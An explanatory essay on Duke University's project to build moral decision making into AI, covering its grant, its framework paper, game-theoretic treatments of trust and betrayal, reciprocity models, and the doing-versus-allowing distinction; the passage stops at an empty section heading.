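# The Duke project on moral decision making in AI: game theory, machine learning and moral philosophy

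## What was the Duke project, and why did it want a general framework?

*How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* was a research project at Duke University. It aimed to build a computer program that could make moral judgments. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong led it, with a $200,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from new technology. Duke dates the award from 2015 to 2018. The team tried to extend game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what the others do, to account for wrongs such as betrayal. It also asked people to judge moral cases and trained programs on their answers. This work with people's judgments led to a working algorithm for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

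*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) sets out both routes and the case for them. This five-page framework paper appeared at the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting of AI researchers, in the "Blue Sky" track for ideas about where research should go. It contains no experiment, so its claims rest on argument and example.

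### The grant and the team

The grant came from the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, which the institute calls the first peer-reviewed programme for keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial. In the first round the institute awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, so Duke's share was about 3 per cent. Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had donated the money (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*). Some other grantees planned to study very advanced systems, for instance how to build an agent that does not resist correction by its programmers. Conitzer told an interviewer in 2016 that the Duke team was leaving rogue AI aside to work on the hard choices people already face every day.

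Conitzer held professorships in computer science, economics and philosophy. Sinnott-Armstrong worked in the philosophy department, and Jana Schaich Borg, the third senior member, at Duke's Social Science Research Institute. Students joined them through Bass Connections, a Duke programme that brings faculty and students together in research teams. Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*, the page for the first team, lists doctoral students from computer science, philosophy and statistics, and three undergraduates, including Rachel Freedman. The kidney study grew out of Freedman's honours thesis, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (2017), and John Dickerson of the University of Maryland joined that work. Max Kramer and Yuan Deng wrote the framework paper with the three senior members. Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial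 Intelligence (2018-2019)* lists Deng as a doctoral student in computer science.

In 2017–18 the student team worked on the kidney algorithm, on experiments with the trust game (one player hands over money and hopes to get some of it back) and on a survey of whether people or computers should make various decisions. The grant's end date was in 2018, but Conitzer continued to lead such teams until 2021, according to Duke University's *Vincent Conitzer*.

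*Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) lists two Future of Life Institute grants, numbered 2016-158697 and 2017-174867, under the same project title. But the institute's page for the project shows a single award of $200,000, and Duke also shows a single award spanning all these years. The two numbers most likely mark later payments of the same grant, though none of these records confirms this.

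### What the team promised

The team's starting complaint was that most AI systems of the time based their decisions on consequences alone, according to the abstract published by the Future of Life Institute. People also consider rights (such as privacy), roles (such as those in a family), past actions (such as promises), and motives and intentions. The team called these "morally relevant features", properties of an action or a person that bear on what is right, and set out to build them into a machine.

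The team first had to identify the factors that influence people's moral judgments. It proposed to do this by reviewing theories in moral philosophy, running surveys, and using machine learning. These methods can produce different results. Philosophical theories describe what ought to matter, surveys record what people say matters, and machine learning may detect what actually influences them, including factors they would be ashamed of, such as a patient's race. The abstract leaves open which method should take precedence when the results differ.

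Next, the team would "use and extend game theory and social choice theory" to make the features more precise, weigh them against one another when they conflict, and put them into a system.

A game theorist begins by specifying the players, what each can do and when, and how well each fares at every possible ending. This is usually drawn as a game tree. In January 2017 slides that share the framework paper's title, Conitzer and colleagues drew one for a small card game. Chance deals player 1 a king or a jack, player 1 raises or checks, and player 2 calls or folds. Each of the eight endings has a payoff. A "solution concept" is a rule for identifying the actions players will or should choose, and the standard ones assume that each player pursues only her own payoff. Because a game tree records earlier moves, it seemed a promising way to define wrongs that depend on the past.

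Social choice theory is the study of rules for combining many people's judgments into one decision. The choice of rule matters because majority voting between pairs of options can fail to pick a winner. Suppose three people rank three patients for a single kidney. The first ranks them Ann, Ben, Cal; the second Ben, Cal, Ann; and the third Cal, Ann, Ben. Two of the three put Ann above Ben, two put Ben above Cal, and two put Cal above Ann. No patient beats both of the others, so some further rule has to settle who gets the kidney. In the framework paper, Conitzer and colleagues expect social choice theory to help when people disagree about morality itself. Designers might, for example, build a model of each person's values and combine the models' outputs by a vote.

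Neither theory produces moral weights on its own, however. Game theorists take the payoffs as given, and social choice theorists take each person's ranking as given, so someone still has to find out how much a broken promise weighs against a saved life. This may be why learning from human judgments grew in importance between the two documents. In the grant abstract, machine learning only identifies features, but in the framework paper it is a complete method for reaching a verdict.

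The team mainly promised to build a system "capable of making plausible moral judgments and decisions in realistic scenarios". The abstract gives no test for "plausible" and names no scenarios, so the abstract alone does not show what would have counted as failure. The team also hoped that the work would one day help highly advanced AI systems act ethically, and so be more robust and beneficial.

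The team also expected the program to help people. A person could compare her own verdict with the program's, and a mismatch might reveal that she had favoured a friend or overlooked a relevant fact. This could work for an individual's lapses, since a program that draws on many people's answers will not share her friendships. It is less clear how it would work for a prejudice that most respondents hold, because the program would have learned it too. The team later returned to the idea. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* records a grant of $205,147 to Duke, from July 2018 to August 2020, for a proposal by Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong to use algorithms to counter ignorance, confusion and partiality in moral judgment.

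### Why consequences were not enough

The complaint about consequences has a precise target. The standard recipe for a rational choice in AI is to maximise expected utility. The designer gives every possible outcome *o* a number *U(o)* for how good it is. For each available action *a*, the program multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action will bring it about, and adds up the results:

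EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. If *U* measures overall welfare, this method is a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good. Utilitarianism is the best-known kind of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

Conitzer and colleagues test this way of deciding against a familiar case from moral philosophy, in which a doctor could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save two or even five others. Let *U* be the number of people who survive, and suppose each of five transplants has an 80 per cent chance of success. Killing the healthy patient scores 5 × 0.8 = 4 and leaving him alone scores 1, so the program chooses to operate. Most people think this is plainly wrong, and more reliable surgery would take the program further from their view by raising the score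 for killing him.

Counting survivors leaves out several moral considerations, which the framework paper draws from ethics and moral psychology. If the doctor kills the patient, she does harm, whereas if she refrains, she allows harm that disease is causing. She would also be killing intentionally, which counts against her. Many people hold a general rule against killing, which they don't reconsider each time breaking it would save more lives. The patient has rights, presumably including a right over his own body, and the doctor's role commits her to the people in her care.

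The authors also count the past as morally relevant. An act may be ungrateful because it harms someone who once helped the person acting, disloyal because it betrays a friend, or untrustworthy because it breaks a promise. People also consider whether someone deserves what happens to him, for example because he won a competition or committed a crime. Two acts can differ in all these ways even if they lead to exactly the same future.

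A consequentialist can reply that *U* doesn't have to be a head count. It could give "one man dead because his doctor killed him" a far lower number than "one man dead of kidney failure", and the program would then leave the healthy patient alone. *U* could also include later effects, such as people no longer going to hospital, but that fix is fragile because it makes the wrongness of the killing depend on whether people find out. Distinguishing between kinds of death does save the formula, but it puts all the moral judgments into the choice of *U*. Somebody must still decide how much worse a killing is than a death from disease, and whether a promise changes the figure and by how much. The Duke team wanted to answer those questions. The organ case therefore counts against the simple utilities that AI researchers tend to use, but not against the mathematics of expected utility.

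The team reports that most people find the killing in the organ case immoral. It treats this as a reason to want a different kind of machine, but doesn't argue that most people are right. It claims that a machine with these further factors could make safer and more robust decisions, do more good, and be accepted by more kinds of people. The organ case gives good support to the claim about acceptance, but the paper offers little support for the other three.

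### The case for a general method

A machine that takes account of rights and roles could still be built for only one job. A hospital could write its own rules for transplants, and a car maker could write its own for crashes. The framework paper gives a four-step argument against relying only on such separate sets of rules.

The first reason comes from the history of AI, where researchers have gained a great deal from methods that do not depend on the application. The paper's example is the Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which each action changes the situation with some probability and brings some reward. A warehouse manager deciding when to reorder stock and a robot finding its way down a corridor can both fit this model, so a faster way to solve such models helps with both. The underlying idea in both cases is to maximise expected utility.

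The authors then claim that morality has no comparable tool. Utilitarianism applies to every choice, so this claim depends on the organ case, which is their reason for thinking utilitarianism gives unacceptable answers. Other moral theories fail because they aren't specific enough for a machine to apply. The authors want an "operationalizable" and presumably quantitative theory that determines which particular actions are right or wrong across many situations. For that, a machine needs a language for describing the structure of an action, a list of the features that matter, and rules for how those features interact, none of which a principle such as "treat people with respect" provides.

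The third step is that rules made for one kind of case don't carry over to others. A rule about when a car may swerve doesn't help in choosing between two kidney patients. Without a general theory, designers would have to start again in each field. The Duke researchers concede that special-purpose solutions may be possible for cars and for kidneys, but they worry about the long run, as machines take on more kinds of decisions.

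They conclude from this that a general method is worth looking for. They call the two routes promising but allow that others may exist.

The weak point is the analogy in the first step. In the history the Duke researchers cite, a procedure for solving problems carried over from one application to the next, but the values did not. An engineer who uses a Markov decision process still has to write the rewards for her own warehouse or robot. If morality follows the same pattern, we should expect at most a portable procedure for finding and applying moral values, with fresh values for each field. But the researchers say the primary goal is to identify abstract features that hold across domains, and the history of expected utility gives no evidence that such features exist.

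The third step is also disputable. Professions make many of their moral decisions by following local rules, such as triage protocols in hospitals, and those rules contain knowledge that no general theory has. A designer who borrows a protocol that doctors have argued over for decades may do better than one who applies a general method badly.

### Principles or examples

There were two obvious ways to build the general method, top-down and bottom-up. The framework paper takes these terms from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on moral machines. In top-down design, the programmer gives the machine moral principles, which it applies to the facts. In bottom-up design, the machine learns to judge new cases from cases that have already been judged.

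Freedman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the framework paper, describe problems with each approach. The top-down approach requires choosing a moral theory, and philosophers disagree about which one is correct. The theories are also vague and run into conflicts in real life, and a machine that follows one may do something terrible. For example, a computer told to minimize harm might calculate that killing all humans would minimize harm in the long run.

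Bottom-up design depends on labelled data, meaning example cases that each come with a human verdict. The Conitzer and colleagues slides give a toy table in which each row marks a few features as present or absent and ends in a yes or a no. A learning program looks for a pattern in the rows that it can use to predict the last column of a new row. In a moral version, the features might be "breaks a promise" or "saves a life", and the last column would hold a person's verdict of right or wrong. Freedman and colleagues compare this to Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to build a program like a child's mind and then educate it. They worry that the program may rely on surface details that happen to predict the answers in its examples, and so fail in new surroundings. People also can't justify or check its verdict if they can't see why it judged an act wrong.

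The Duke project's two routes roughly match this division. The student team called its game theory top-down and its kidney work bottom-up, and Freedman also used "bottom-up" in her thesis. By 2020 she and her co-authors had changed the label to "hybrid", which is more accurate. Before giving any program the kidney choices, the researchers fixed a short list of patient characteristics it could use, with the help of a survey about what ought to count. That list is a small piece of moral theory, and the program could not learn to use anything outside it.

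### Can one method serve many domains?

The fixed list makes the method harder to generalize, because each new use needs its own list. Freedman and colleagues write that their hybrid method suits "constrained domains where it is clear which features of acts are morally relevant", which is a narrower aim than the framework paper's. They also state that a system able to judge across a broad range of settings would probably need a common-sense understanding of the human world, and that AI systems lacked it. Language models developed since 2020 make that last claim less certain, but they don't change the point about clear features.

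The weaker idea, that one procedure can move between fields, has some support. Freedman and colleagues point to Ritesh Noothigattu and others, who applied a version of the procedure to self-driving cars. They collected people's judgments about crashes, such as whether a car should hit a pedestrian or a wall, and combined them into a decision. Cars need automated decisions because they must act faster than any person could, while kidney exchanges need them because there are too many possible matchings for a person to search. Even so, the steps of asking people, modelling their answers and combining the models were much the same.

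These are only two fields, though, and they are similar. In both, someone must choose which of a few strangers lives, and the researchers can describe each stranger in a few words. Neither involves privacy, promises or family roles, all of which the team had named in its grant abstract. Success with self-driving cars and kidney allocation is therefore weak evidence that a machine could decide well whether to pass on a secret.

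The stronger idea, that the same abstract features recur everywhere, is harder to assess, though there is some evidence for it. Conitzer and colleagues list fault, meaning which of the people involved caused the accident, among the natural features of a car crash. In the kidney study, people thought a policy should consider aspects of a patient's health that he could have controlled, such as heavy drinking. Both seem to concern whether a person brought the danger on himself. If so, a program that had learned from car crashes how much weight people give to fault might be able to use that in allocating kidneys. But somebody would first have to tell it that having five drinks a day is a kind of fault and having skin cancer is not, and many people would dispute the first claim because alcohol dependence is itself an illness.

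## Can game theory say why betraying trust is wrong?

The Duke team's attempt to extend game theory began with betrayal. Its main example is the trust game, which the economists Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe proposed in 1995 to measure trust and trustworthiness. In the version that Conitzer and colleagues describe, player 1 starts with $100. She may give any amount of it back to the experimenter, who triples that amount and gives it to player 2. Player 2 then returns as much as he likes to player 1, and the game ends. For instance, if she gives up $50, he receives $150. If he then returns $75, she finishes with $125 and he has $75.

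### Solving the game for selfish players

To keep the game tree small, Conitzer and colleagues let player 1 give only $0, $50 or $100, and let player 2 return only multiples of $100. That leaves seven endings:

| Player 1 gives | Player 2 receives | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | nothing | $100 | $0 |
| $50 | $150 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
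| $50 | $150 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $100 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $300 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

The usual way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which starts from the last decision and works back to the first. Suppose each player wants only to make as much money as possible. If player 2 has received $150, he can finish with $150 or $50, so he returns nothing. He also returns nothing if he has received $300. Player 1 can work this out in advance. Giving $0, $50 or $100 will leave her with $100, $50 or $0, so she gives nothing and the game ends at (100, 0), with her payoff written first. Both players would be better off at (150, 50) or (200, 100), but those endings require player 2 to return money, which he has no selfish reason to do.

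This result is called a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a plan for the whole game, and nobody can gain by changing only their own plan. That condition alone would let player 2 plan to return $100 after a full gift, since player 1 gains nothing by making the gift and player 2 never has to carry out the plan. A subgame perfect equilibrium also requires each player's plan to be the best one at decisions that nobody reaches. It is a refinement of John Nash's concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* singles out John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten for their work on such refinements.

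People don't play the trust game this way. Conitzer and colleagues cite the 1995 experiment as showing that people generally give money in both roles, and they doubt that players just fail to do the backward induction, because the game is so simple. A taste for gambling doesn't explain player 1's gift either, since many people who trust in this game are unwilling to take the same risk in a lottery, according to *The evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (2020).

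The Duke researchers think a likely reason is that many people feel it would be wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has given him some of her money. Player 1 expects him to feel this, so her gift is a reasonable investment even if she is selfish. The experiment doesn't establish this explanation, though, because player 2 might also return money out of generosity.

### Why altruism isn't enough

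Game theorists can drop the assumption of selfishness and keep backward induction. They change the payoffs at the endings to include concern for the other player, and then solve the tree as before. Murray, Garg and Nagi (2021), in *Limited-trust equilibria*, discuss a standard formula for this:

u′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) uᵢ + αᵢ u

Here uᵢ is the player's own payoff, u is the total for all players, and αᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how altruistic the player is. In a two-player game, player 2 therefore maximises his own payoff plus α times player 1's.

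This kind of altruism doesn't even lead player 2 to send money back in the trust game. Sending back $100 costs him $100 and is worth only α × $100 to him, so he keeps the money unless α is 1, in which case he is indifferent. A different formula could lead him to send some back, for example one in which an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to the poorer player. But any such formula has a deeper problem, which is easier to see in a smaller game.

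The 2017 slides by Conitzer and colleagues contain a "parking game", for which they give only the moves and the payoffs. In a story that fits them, player 1 is waiting for a parking spot and her car is blocking player 2. If she keeps waiting, she gets 3 and he gets 0. If she moves aside, he can either pass, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the spot, which gives her 0 and him 3. A selfish player 2 would steal it, so a selfish player 1 keeps waiting and the result is (3, 0), although both would prefer (4, 1).

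An altruistic player 2 passes if 1 + 4α is greater than 3, that is, if α is above one half. So altruism can produce the right behaviour here. Now suppose that player 1 moved only because a parking attendant ordered her out of the way. Player 2 faces the same two outcomes with the same payoffs, so he will do what he did before, whatever his α. Many people would see a difference, because it is rude to take the spot after the attendant's order but worse to take it from someone who moved to let you by.

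Murray and colleagues also object that, under the altruism formula, a player who would give up €1 so that someone else gains €2 must also give up €100 so that someone else gains €200. They add that in a large group, even a slightly altruistic player may sacrifice nearly everything, because small benefits to many people add up. They propose a limit, δ, on what a player will give up in any one game. Within that limit, the player chooses whatever gives the highest total payoff, in the hope that others will do the same for him later. In computer trials on randomly generated two-player games, players with the same modest limit each gained about δ per game on average.

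Passing in the parking game raises the total from 3 to 5 but lowers player 2's payoff by 2, so he passes if his limit is at least 2. But he would also pass after the attendant's order. In the trust game, returning money leaves the total unchanged, so the limited-trust rule gives player 2 no reason to do it. The rule represents investment in future favours, not a debt to player 1 for what she has already done.

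There is evidence that people care about this history. "People care not only about outcomes, but about how outcomes came to be," the economist Iris Bohnet said in the Harvard Magazine article *Games of Trust and Betrayal*. She and Richard Zeckhauser developed the idea of "betrayal aversion", building on the finding that people dislike risk.

Conitzer and colleagues describe betrayal as a case where player 1 knowingly gives player 2 a chance to benefit them both, and player 2 uses it to benefit himself even more while significantly hurting her. They argue that a modeller can't capture this by first adjusting the payoffs for how much the players care about each other and then solving the game.

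A defender of ordinary game theory could reply that the modeller can lower player 2's payoff at any ending that involves a betrayal, because only one path leads to each ending of a tree. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, states the general principle that a player's utility should already cover everything about the outcome that matters to him, including its effects on others. If we take 5 from player 2's payoff for stealing the spot after a voluntary move, stealing is worth −2 to him and he passes.

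This works, but the modeller has to know which endings are betrayals, and she can't tell that from the ending alone. Suppose player 1 would be fined heavily for waiting, so that her payoff for waiting is −5. She would then move aside even if she expected player 2 to steal the spot, so she isn't relying on him. The ending in which he steals still has the payoffs (0, 3), but the case for calling it a betrayal is much weaker, even though the only change is to a branch that neither player took. In a longer game, the value of such a branch depends on what both players would go on to do there, so the modeller has to solve part of the game to find out what player 1 gave up. This is why Conitzer and colleagues say that solving the game and assessing what the players owe each other must go together, and call for "moral solution concepts" that do both.

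### Solving the game, changing the preferences and solving it again

Conitzer had already worked on such a concept several years before the Duke project, in Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*. As the framework paper summarises it, the method solves the game, modifies the players' preferences based on the solution, and repeats the process. After the modification, player 2 wants to make sure that player 1 gets at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless this would leave him with less than he would have had in that solution.

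The slides say the concept captures the parking game, and the summary shows how. The selfish solution is (3, 0). Player 2 now wants player 1 to get at least 3, provided he gets at least 0 himself. If he steals the spot, she gets 0, so he passes instead. Player 1 foresees this and moves aside, so the new solution is (4, 1). In the next round, player 2 wants her to get at least 4 while he gets at least 1. Passing still achieves that, so the solution stays the same.

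The trust game takes longer. The selfish solution is (100, 0), so in the next round player 2 wants player 1 to finish with at least $100. If she gives $50, he has to return $100, because returning nothing would leave her with only $50. If she gives $100, he only has to return $100 and can keep $200. Player 1 therefore gets $100 by giving nothing, $150 by giving $50, and $100 by giving everything. She gives $50, and the solution moves to (150, 50).

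As a result, in the next round Player 2 wants Player 1 to have at least $150, as long as he has at least $50 himself. After a gift of $100, returning $100 is no longer enough, so he returns $200 and keeps $100. Player 1 therefore gives everything, and the solution becomes (200, 100). Another round changes nothing, because each player already gets as much as in the previous round's solution.

In this example, every change of solution makes both players $50 better off. The sequence also partly explains what is wrong with betrayal, because if player 2 could not be relied on to return part of the money, both players would be stuck at (100, 0). But this doesn't show that returning it is in his interest once he has the money, since he would still get $300 by keeping it all. Letchford and colleagues add the new preference to the game and work out its consequences mathematically, but they don't prove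 that he ought to have it.

The final answer also demands more than a ban on betrayal would. The framework paper explains the modification as player 2 coming to value player 1 getting back at least what she gave. Returning $100 after a gift of $100 would achieve that. He has to return $200 only because the second solution raised what she could expect. One can defend the higher figure, since player 1 could have given $50 and finished with $150, so giving everything makes sense only if she can expect at least that much. Still, many people might think that a player 2 who returned $100 was stingy but had not betrayed her.

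The increase also depends on the tree letting player 2 return only multiples of $100. After the gift of $50, he would have been content to return $50. If he could return multiples of $50, then in the second round he would return exactly what player 1 gave. She would finish with $100 whatever she did, so backward induction wouldn't determine which action she should choose.

Megiddo studies ties of this kind. He calls a choice friendly if it is the best one for the other player among the actions that are equally good for the person choosing. In his main example, player 1 decides whether player 2 gets 1 or 0, and then player 2 decides whether player 1 gets 1 or 0. Neither choice directly affects the chooser's own payoff. Player 2 can adopt a tit-for-tat rule, by which he is friendly only if player 1 was friendly. Player 1 then does best by being friendly, and both get 1.

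If player 1 breaks her tie in the trust game by giving all $100, the result is (100, 200) and stays there in later rounds. If she breaks it the other way, the game stays at (100, 0). So a small change in the amounts that player 2 may return can move the solution from (200, 100) to (100, 200), or back to no trust. The framework paper's summary gives no rule for handling ties, and a machine that used the concept would need one.

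Another problem is that the modified preference does not depend on how much player 2 gives up. Suppose stealing the parking spot is worth 1,000 to him because he is taking a dying passenger to hospital. The selfish solution is still (3, 0), and passing still gives player 1 more than 3 and player 2 more than 0, so player 2 passes. Most people would excuse him for taking the spot. A strict rule against betrayal protects people from a clever player who can always find an excuse, but it also forbids betrayal when there is a good reason for it.

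The concept applies only to games with two players and perfect information, which means that each player can see the full state of the game, as in chess. Many real cases of trust are more like poker, where players hide their cards. A person who lends money to a friend may not know whether he failed to repay it because he lost his job or because he never meant to. The two-player limit is also restrictive because keeping faith may harm a third party, for example when an official owes a favour in return for a bribe. Conitzer and colleagues name extending the concept to more players and to imperfect information as directions for research. They also recognise that game trees may leave out morally important facts, such as whether someone does harm or allows it.

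### Was this missing from game theory?

Speaking about the project in 2016, Conitzer said that pure altruism is easy to handle in game theory, but that the feeling of owing someone for their previous actions is "missing from the game theory literature", as Kumar reports. Taken literally, this was wrong, since his own paper with Letchford and Jain dealt with this feeling. Megiddo had also argued, in a 2003 IBM research report, that players' preferences may change during a game, so that one player comes to value another's welfare positively or negatively depending on what the other has done. Economists, too, already had an established family of models of reciprocity.

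The economist Matthew Rabin published the best-known of these models in 1993. In it, players like to reward people who mean to be kind to them and punish people who mean to be unkind. Whether an action is kind depends on what the person taking it expected to happen, so a player's utility depends partly on his beliefs about the other player's beliefs.

Surprisingly, player 1's confident trust and player 2's good behaviour can't both be part of an equilibrium in Rabin's model of the parking game. Suppose that player 1 moves aside because she is certain that player 2 will pass. She then expects payoffs of (4, 1) from moving and (3, 0) from waiting. Since moving is better for both of them, Rabin's definition doesn't count waiting as a serious alternative, so her choice is not especially kind. Player 2 then has no kindness to repay and steals the spot.

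Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger published a model in 2004 for games in which people take turns. It avoids this problem by treating waiting as a real alternative, because waiting would have protected player 1 from theft. In their model player 2 maximises

own payoff + Y × (his kindness to her) × (her kindness to him, as he sees it)

where Y measures how much he cares about reciprocity. A person's kindness is the payoff he means to give the other player, minus the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given.

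In the parking game, passing gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and stealing gives her 0. The midpoint is 2, so player 2's kindness is +2 if he passes and −2 if he steals. If he believes that she expected him to pass, then he believes she moved aside intending to give him 1 rather than 0. The midpoint is 0.5, so her kindness is +0.5. Passing is therefore worth 1 + Y to him and stealing is worth 3 − Y, so he passes if Y is greater than 1. If the attendant had ordered her to move, her kindness would be 0 because she had no choice, and he would steal the spot. The model therefore predicts different behavior in two cases where altruism predicts the same behavior.

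In both the reciprocity model and the 2008 concept, player 2's concern for player 1 should depend on player 1's choice. To use the reciprocity model, a designer has to estimate Y and work out what each player believes about the other's expectations. The 2008 concept, as the framework paper summarises it, requires only the tree and its payoffs, which is a great advantage for a program. But the reciprocity model can weigh a debt against what player 2 would lose by repaying it. With 1,000 at stake, player 2 would take the parking spot unless Y were enormous.

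The reciprocity model also implies that player 2 owes player 1 more if he thinks she expected him to steal the spot than if he thinks she trusted him. In the first case, he believes she meant to give him 3, so her kindness rises from 0.5 to 1.5. This seems backwards for betrayal, which is worst when the victim was relying on you, though it may describe gratitude for a sacrifice well. The 2008 concept avoids this problem because it is based on what player 1 could have had, not on what she expected.

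A more generous reading of Conitzer's remark is that he was thinking of rules for machines. He went on to ask how to make a solution concept of this kind sensible, and how to compute it. The complaint is more reasonable on this reading, because economists built the reciprocity models mainly to explain what people do, whereas the Duke team wanted to say what it means to act ethically. Even so, the reciprocity models were the obvious starting point and rival, and the framework paper doesn't discuss them.

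### The concept that the team reported in 2016

By September 2016 the team had apparently gone beyond the 2008 paper. According to the progress note that Kumar published, Conitzer and his colleagues were defining new concepts of ethical action in games and had completed one. They had outlined an axiomatic proof to justify it, which involves listing properties that any acceptable rule should have and showing that the proposed rule follows from them. They had also designed a heuristic algorithm, a shortcut that isn't guaranteed to work, and it appeared to be highly effective at computing the solutions. The note doesn't include the rule or the axioms.

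The team planned to test its concepts by having people play variants of the trust game, and had begun to build online software so that players in different places could take part at the same time. It would use the data to understand people's moral reasoning and refine the concepts. However, what people do with money can differ from what they think is right. If most people in player 2's role returned less than the concept required, the concept might be too demanding, or most people might have given in to temptation. To tell these apart, the researchers would also have to ask the players, and perhaps some onlookers, how wrong they considered each return.

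None of this work seems to have been published. The framework paper came out a few months after the progress note, but it describes only the 2008 concept and leaves new ones to future research. The only "ethical" solution concept in Duke University's *Publications of Vincent Conitzer*, which runs to 2024, is the one from 2008. Conitzer's 2022 CV shows no successor among his journal papers or his main conference papers since 2010. It lists two papers with Yuan Deng on "disarmament games", from 2017 and 2018, but the 2017 slides present these separately from the moral solution concept. Neither list has a paper on the trust-game experiments, although a student team was working on them in 2017–18. There may still be a workshop paper or a manuscript.

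Conitzer returned to strategic trust without relying on ethics. Duke's list includes his 2023 paper with Vojtěch Kovařík and Caspar Oesterheld on games in which one player can simulate another. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) applies the same idea to a general form of the trust game. Player 1 can walk out or choose how far to trust player 2, who can cooperate or defect. If player 1 can run a copy of player 2 before she decides, a player 2 who would exploit her may lose the deal, so he can do better by being trustworthy. This could be useful for dealings between programs, which are easier to copy than people. But it gives player 2 no reason to cooperate with someone who trusted him without running a copy first.

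## Which moral differences does a game tree leave out?

Conitzer and colleagues give an example of a game tree that leaves out something many people think matters morally. A runaway train will certainly kill one innocent person, player 2, unless player 1 switches it to another track, where it will certainly kill another innocent person, player 3. Many philosophers and many other people think switching the train would be wrong, because player 1 would be killing someone instead of letting someone die.

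In the slides by Conitzer and colleagues, the tree has a single decision with two branches. Leaving the train alone gives the three players payoffs of (0, −100, 0), and switching it gives (0, 0, −100). Swapping the names of players 2 and 3 turns each branch into the other. So any rule that uses only the tree, and doesn't depend on how the players are numbered, must give both actions the same verdict. The branches are labelled "do nothing" and "move train to other track", but such labels are formally not part of the game.

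No solution concept can avoid this problem. Lowering player 1's payoff for switching would break the symmetry, but only because the modeller has already decided that switching is worse.

### Marking one action as passive

Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one action at every decision point in the tree as "passive", such as leaving the train alone. They don't say how much the mark should count, so a designer needs a further rule. She might add a penalty of *k* for any death that an active choice brings about. With one person on each track, the total penalty is 100 + *k* for switching and 100 for leaving the train alone, so the program leaves it alone for any positive *k*. With five people on the first track, the penalty for leaving the train alone is 500, so the program switches if *k* is less than 400. An absolute ban on killing corresponds to an infinite *k*.

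The mark is easy to place here because the train moves by itself and player 1 is a bystander. It is harder to place for a doctor who switches off a ventilator at a dying patient's request. The patient would have kept breathing if the doctor hadn't touched the switch, so switching it off looks active. Yet doctors commonly regard withdrawing treatment as letting the patient die of the disease, much like not starting treatment. If a greedy heir flipped the same switch, most people would say that he killed the patient. The movement and the result are the same, but only the doctor has the authority to stop the treatment. If the ventilator instead shut down unless the doctor renewed it each morning, she could end the treatment by doing nothing, though it is hard to believe that the machine's design changes what she may do.

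A self-driving car has to keep turning its wheels to stay in its lane on a bend, so "doing nothing" could mean holding the wheels still, which would take the car off the road, or following the lane. Suppose the modeller chooses following the lane, and there is a pedestrian ahead. Braking is then active and running her over is passive. But a car that runs over a pedestrian kills her, whereas the bystander at the switch who does nothing only lets people die. The passive label doesn't distinguish between the two.

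A modeller could assign the label by a general rule. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, count a choice as inaction if it leaves unchanged what would otherwise happen. In one of their examples, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one version he waits for instructions, and in the other he will go ahead unless someone stops him. Saying nothing to him counts as inaction in both versions, but the deer lives on in the first and dies in the second. The rule also gives definite answers in the harder cases, though they are disputed. It counts switching off the ventilator as action and driving on into the pedestrian as inaction.

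Lee and colleagues gave eight language models 218 such pairs and counted how often each model chose inaction in both versions. The rate ranged from 6 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 per cent for a small Gemma 3 model. These rates are higher than they would be for moral questions in general, because the researchers kept only scenarios that simulated moral philosophers disagreed about.

They treat this pattern as a bias. If a model's advice is to let a scheduled operation go ahead, but not to arrange the same operation for the same patient, that advice isn't based on the medical evidence. This argument is convincing for surgery, but someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die would also choose inaction in the train case, whichever track the train was already on. A program with the passive label would do so by design. Whether that is a merit or a defect depends on whether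 the distinction between doing and allowing harm is sound.

There is also some evidence that people's moral judgments affect their judgments about causation. *The good, the bad, and the timely* discusses an experiment in which a professor and an administrative assistant both contributed to a shortage of pens, but only the professor broke a rule. Participants rated the professor as more of a cause of the problem. If people distinguish doing from allowing in a similar way, then which action they call passive depends partly on who they think is in the wrong. A program that relied on their labels would then be reproducing the moral judgment of the person who drew the tree.

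### What people deserve

Conitzer and colleagues also consider what each person deserves. If this depends only on what that person did earlier in the same game, a solution concept based on the whole tree might capture it. If it depends on something outside the game, such as a previous criminal conviction, they think the representation needs a further extension.

A modeller could start the tree earlier. If player 2 in the trust game cheated player 1 last year, the tree could include that deal. But game theory has no rule for how far back to go, and the cheating may itself have been revenge for something earlier.

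The modeller could instead give each person a number for desert and multiply his payoffs by it. If player 3 has a conviction for tax fraud and gets 0.8, his death counts as 80 instead of 100, and without a passive label the program would switch the train towards him. Most people would reject this, although many would accept the same conviction as a reason not to make him treasurer of a charity. The modeller therefore needs a number for each combination of past conduct and thing at stake, which is close to writing a separate rule for each kind of case.

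### Roles and relationships

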